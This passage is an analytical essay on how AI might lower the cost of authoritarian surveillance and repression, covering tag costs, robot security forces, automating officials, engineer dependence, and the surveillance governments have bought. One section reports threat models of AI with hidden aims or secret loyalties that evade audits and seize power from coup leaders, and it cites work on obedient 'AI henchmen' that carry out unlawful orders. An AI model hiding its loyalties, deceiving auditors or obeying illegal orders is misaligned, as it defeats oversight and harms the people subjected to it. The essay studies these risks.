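In Bostrom's thought experiment, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Software analyses the video and sound as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If this cost about $140 a person each year, Bostrom wrote, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He thought the system would probably save money overall, because it would reduce crime and the need for ordinary police, courts and prisons.

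The $140 per person illustrates how far the price might fall. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it came to about $1.1 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. It was below 1 per cent only at purchasing-power prices, which allow for most things being cheaper in poor countries. For the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the total would be about $1.16 trillion. That is just under 1 per cent of world output at market rates (roughly $120 trillion a year) and a little over half of 1 per cent at purchasing-power prices (roughly $210 trillion). Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and computers, while purchasing-power prices are the better guide to wages.

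The same tag would be a much heavier burden in a poor country. Where output is $1,000 a head, it would cost 14 per cent of that. Tagging everyone in China would cost about 1.4 trillion yuan a year, at least three quarters of what the country probably plans to spend on public security in 2026.

If the $140 pays only for equipment and computing, the officers at the monitoring stations are an extra expense. Suppose one officer is always on duty for every 1,000 people. After holidays and sickness, an officer works about 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so each post needs about five officers. They would then make up 0.5 per cent of the population, the same share as the Stasi's staff in the 1980s. Worldwide, that is more than 40 million people. If half the population works and an officer costs as much as an average worker produces, the officers would cost 1 per cent of output, about as much as the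 tags.

The number of officers the system needs depends on how often the software requires a human check. If a check takes five minutes, one officer on duty for 1,000 people can check each of them twice a week. If each person needed a check only once a year, one officer on duty could cover about 105,000 people, and 400,000 officers would be enough for the whole world. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Without human checks, even a small error rate causes thousands of wrongful punishments, but alerts that wait for a human pile up and remove the speed that made the software attractive.

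A ruler who only wants to stay in power could manage with less surveillance than a tag provides, since most adults already carry a phone that records where they go. Bostrom acknowledges that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, but doesn't say whether its benefits would outweigh this risk.

### Cheaper repression, and more of it

Luttwak's imaginary ruler stopped after four steps because the fifth would have cost more than it collected. If artificial intelligence made every step cheaper, he would go further. In the table, output never falls, as Luttwak assumed, and the price still doubles at each step. Amounts are in dollars per person.

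| Price of control | Steps taken | Spent on control | Extra tax | Ruler's gain | Left to each subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 150 | 400 | 250 | 1,400 |
| A tenth | 7 | 127 | 700 | 573 | 1,100 |
| A hundredth | 10 | 102 | 1,000 | 898 | 800 |
| A thousandth | 13 | 82 | 1,300 | 1,218 | 500 |

If the price of control falls to a tenth of its original level, the ruler spends less on control and takes nearly twice as much extra tax. If it falls to a thousandth, he takes everything his subjects don't need to survive. A regime could therefore shrink its security budget while repressing people much more heavily, and anyone who judged it by its spending would think repression was easing.

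Software may make only part of the work cheaper, though. Suppose watching people accounts for half the cost of each step, and arresting, guarding and persuading them accounts for the rest. If only watching becomes ten times cheaper, the first step costs $5.50 instead of $10. The ruler then stops after five steps, one more than before, having spent about $170 to collect $500. He spends more on security than he did at the start, and he can't go much further unless arresting, guarding and persuading also become cheaper. Cheaper watching can also change whom he represses, as Xu found when Chinese counties moved from general benefits to targeted arrests.

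### Finding people and punishing them

The police can use software to find out where a dissident lives, but somebody still has to arrest him. As Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, "Seeing is not enforcing." The people who carry out a ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey, and Lian expects the costs for autocrats to rise in unexpected ways. Better detection might raise costs by creating more work. If the police used to know of 1,000 dissidents and now know of 10,000, they have ten times as many people to question, guard and feed, unless the fear of detection makes some dissidents give up.

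Iran's crackdown in January 2026 supports Lian's argument. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the government used foreign Shia militias as well as its own forces. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the protesters, but they are still people the ruler has to pay and trust.

Some punishments need hardly any enforcers. Red health codes kept bank depositors in Henan from travelling, and a government can also freeze a bank account or block a phone. These methods work best on people who still want to use trains, banks and phones, and much less well on a crowd that has already decided to take risks.

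Machines might eventually control crowds as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that this has restrained rulers. A government can't do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the army may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and policemen can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of the security forces' work.

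Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which focuses on future AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. A head of state might insist on machines that obey him personally, and if war threatened, they might be deployed hastily, before anyone had decided what they should do if he gave an illegal order. After a successful coup, he would not have to share power even with his closest allies, because he could replace them with machines.

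The same problem could arise in government offices long before robots are armed. *Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for government software that is not designed to obey the law and may carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials would. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds that the companies selling such software would struggle to police its use, partly because their contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

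Today's robots can't do a soldier's job, but robots that could would greatly reduce the cost of holding territory. Forethought cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Holding the whole world at 20 soldiers per 1,000 people would take 160 million soldiers. Replacing them with the same number of robots, each working 1,800 hours a year, would cost $5.2 trillion a year at $18 an hour, or about 4 per cent of world output. At $1 an hour, it would cost a quarter of 1 per cent. Neither figure includes weapons or the cost of replacing robots that people destroy.

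Obedient machines would also reduce the waste that agency problems cause. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, even a completely dependent security service pocketed half its budget of 50, which left the ruler a 25 per cent chance of survival. With machines and no theft, the same budget would raise that chance to 50 per cent.

Machines might not have to use much force either. In the earlier example of a city where the police could make 500 arrests a day, protest became worthwhile once a crowd passed 5,000. If machines raised the limit to 5,000 arrests a day, the crowd would have to pass 50,000. Only 10,000 people wanted to protest, so they would all stay at home and the machines would make almost no arrests.

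Lian is right about the security forces of 2026, which still consist mostly of people. Kulveit and colleagues and Forethought describe what could happen once machines can do the same work, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. That work remains expensive until somebody automates it, and its cost could then fall quite suddenly.

### Watching officials, or replacing them

A ruler without robots can still use AI against disobedience by watching the people who work for him. Political scientist Seva Gunitsky's essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), based on an article he wrote with security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats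 it monitored. Better surveillance was possible, but the ruler still needed the officials who opposed it.

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects officials to become less able to resist abuses of power. They can resist now partly because politicians can't see everything officials do or think. But governments are collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. This would let a ruler identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

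Replacing officials with AI removes their power to object. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, need no salary and won't get arrested. These announcements and boasts are better evidence of what rulers want than of what AI can do. Gunitsky writes that if replacing officials with AI worked, a dictator would no longer have to choose between competent subordinates and loyal ones.

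### Machines that the ruler has to trust

A ruler who replaced his officers with machines would still have an agency problem, because he would need to know that the machines would do what he wanted. Forethought considers the possibility that they hide aims their designers didn't intend. A coup that relied on such machines might succeed at first, but the machines might then take power from its leader.

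AI systems might also be secretly loyal to somebody else. Forethought thinks this would most likely be an executive at the company that made them, though it could be an official or a foreign government. In 2025 it judged that developers could still train AI to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover. More capable systems could hide their loyalties much better. Detection should improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its systems.

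Checking machines differs from checking people because copies behave alike. Suppose each of 1,000 human officers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, and they decide independently. About 50 will refuse and the other 950 can carry on. If 1,000 machines run the same program and there is a 5 per cent chance that it will refuse, the ruler will usually have all 1,000, but one time in 20 he will have none. (Real officers also copy each other, as the spread of disobedience in some revolutions shows, so the contrast is less extreme in practice.)

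Testing one program should be much cheaper than vetting 1,000 people. But if the test missed a fault, the ruler could lose his entire force when he needed it. He could protect himself by using programs from several suppliers, as Saddam Hussein used rival intelligence agencies. He would then have to test each program and make them work together, which would use up some of the savings.

A ruler could also use AI to check other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee it closely, and any review may itself depend on AI. If the inspecting system has the same faults as the system it inspects, the ruler pays for a second system without getting an independent check.

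### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Gunitsky thinks these problems will make autocrats less secure. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, whose work is too technical for a ruler to judge. A ruler who replaced thousands of unreliable officials with AI would depend instead on a small group he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers could decide which warnings reach the ruler, and during a revolt they could delay alerts by a few hours.

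Russia has already had to pay to keep people with these skills. When IT workers began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government delayed their military service, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It had to offer these benefits to all of them because it could not know which ones it would need later.

Niu (2026) expects rulers to gradually lose power even if nobody plots against them. He compares AI systems with the administrators of imperial China, who handled so much of the emperor's business that they came to govern in his place. Niu calls this "chancellorization". The ruler keeps his formal authority but can't verify what the intermediary tells him. Failures also become less visible, even when they are no less likely, so his ignorance may make him feel more secure.

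A ruler who can't build advanced AI has to rent it, which makes him depend on foreigners. The United Arab Emirates is building a giant data centre with OpenAI, which will operate it with Oracle, another American company. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A similar interruption could bring down a government whose police and ministries relied on those models.

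Rulers have used foreign guards for centuries, however. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and Gunitsky mentions that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars in 2011 to raise a foreign battalion. Because foreigners have no local faction to put in power, they can be safer for a ruler than local soldiers, as long as their own government approves of the arrangement.

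Satisfying a few people also costs less than satisfying many. Paying 500 indispensable engineers $2 million a year each would cost $1 billion, which a large state could easily afford. Their loyalty might still be expensive, because a rival hoping to take over the country could promise them more. If AI systems learned to maintain themselves, the engineers would lose their leverage over the ruler. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who expected this soon, but Gunitsky himself doesn't expect it in the foreseeable future. Gunitsky's argument is convincing for smaller autocracies that rent their AI, but it is weaker for a dominant power that makes its own, and weaker still if the machines no longer need engineers.

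### When a ruler needs fewer workers

The indirect cost of repression depends on how much of the country's income comes from people. A frightened chemist may stop having ideas, but fear of the secret police doesn't slow down a data centre. If a ruler takes a share t of national income in tax, people produce a share s of it, and repression destroys a share d of what they produce, he loses this fraction of national income in revenue:

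t × s × d

If surveillance reduces what people produce by 17 per cent, the highest estimate for the Stasi, and the ruler takes one third of output, he loses revenue equal to 5.7 per cent of national income when people produce everything. If machines produce nine tenths of output without human help, he loses less than 0.6 per cent. His subjects could suffer as much harm as before, but his revenue would barely fall.

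No economy is close to running without human labour yet. About half of world output pays for human labour, according to Forethought, and most of the rest would also disappear if nobody came to work.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income. These governments need less from their citizens and have less reason to give them a say. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers, so they invested in schools and the rule of law. Kulveit and colleagues think this investment helped turn them into democracies about two generations later. If South African employers could have bought machines instead of training black workers, they would have had little reason to object to apartheid's labour rules.

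In a newsletter about its report, Forethought says that after a coup, a government could defeat strikes and civil disobedience by giving workers' jobs to AI.

Mass unemployment could still make revolt more likely, since people without jobs lose no wages when they rebel. In the model by Bove and colleagues, this raises k, the measure of how attractive a revolt is. Suppose automation doubles the ruler's wealth from 100 to 200 and raises k from 2 to 3. Deterring a revolt completely would then take 75 per cent of his wealth instead of 67 per cent, but he could more easily afford it, because he would have 50 left instead of 33. People who lived on state payments would also have something to lose by rebelling, because he could stop the payments.

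All this depends on the ruler being able to collect the profits. If foreign companies own the machines and run them in data centres abroad, workers in his country may lose their wages while he gains no revenue. A ruler who repressed the few people still inventing better machines could also fall behind his rivals. He therefore benefits most if he controls the machines and no longer needs anyone to improve them.

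### What governments have bought so far

African governments have spent more than $2 billion on surveillance technology. That is less than $1.50 for each of the continent's roughly 1.5 billion people, about a hundredth of what Bostrom's tag would cost per person for one year. This is too little to watch everybody, but it can buy cameras for city centres and software for following known opponents, which may be all that an insecure president wants.

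Imported surveillance equipment may make the greatest difference in countries that are just becoming autocratic. In June 2026 a panel writing for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, argued that China spent decades building neighbourhood committees, local police stations and networks of officials before it added the software. A government without these can now buy important parts of such a system ready-made, often as a "safe city" package. Myanmar's military rulers are interested, as are elected governments in Indonesia and the Philippines. A later government may find it hard to remove a camera network once it is connected to a national identity database.

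The panel is much less impressed by what AI has done for established autocracies. It accepts that surveillance has made anonymous organising much harder in China, and that a system combining biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores has enabled repression on a vast scale in Xinjiang. But the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in dissent. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. The panel also suggests that surveillance and censorship may lower public trust and so increase discontent.

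A rising number of protests doesn't show that the technology fails, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Beraja and colleagues' comparison, which found that facial recognition reduced unrest, is a better test. Both findings can be true if grievances grew faster than the police's ability to suppress them. A wage protest at one factory also poses little danger to the national government, so the Communist Party may tolerate many such protests while preventing the organised opposition it fears.

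Surveillance systems can also serve political repression when nobody designed them for it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They included American number-plate readers, British police vans with facial recognition and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a Chinese police system. Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies. They found the same ones in both, though in different combinations:

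- police use of data that the government collected for other purposes
- gaps in the law that leave misuse unpunished
- staff who ignore the rules for human oversight
- data that identifies members of vulnerable groups

Systems split among many agencies and companies were not reliably safer than centralised ones, because each participant could leave responsibility to the others. The study covers only six cases with enough public information in English, so it can't show how common these features are. But it suggests that a new autocrat might not have to pay for much of his surveillance system, because a freer government would already have built it.

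AI can also help a ruler's opponents. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a report by Steve Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but also gives activists new ways to organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Molly Roberts told Truex that she expects AI to resemble social media, which people used both to organise and to repress, and which helped whichever side used it better. The comparison seems right for persuasion and organising, where a small group with a good model can compete with a ministry. It is less reassuring when a ruler uses force, because activists can't use AI to stop a massacre, even if it helps them expose it.
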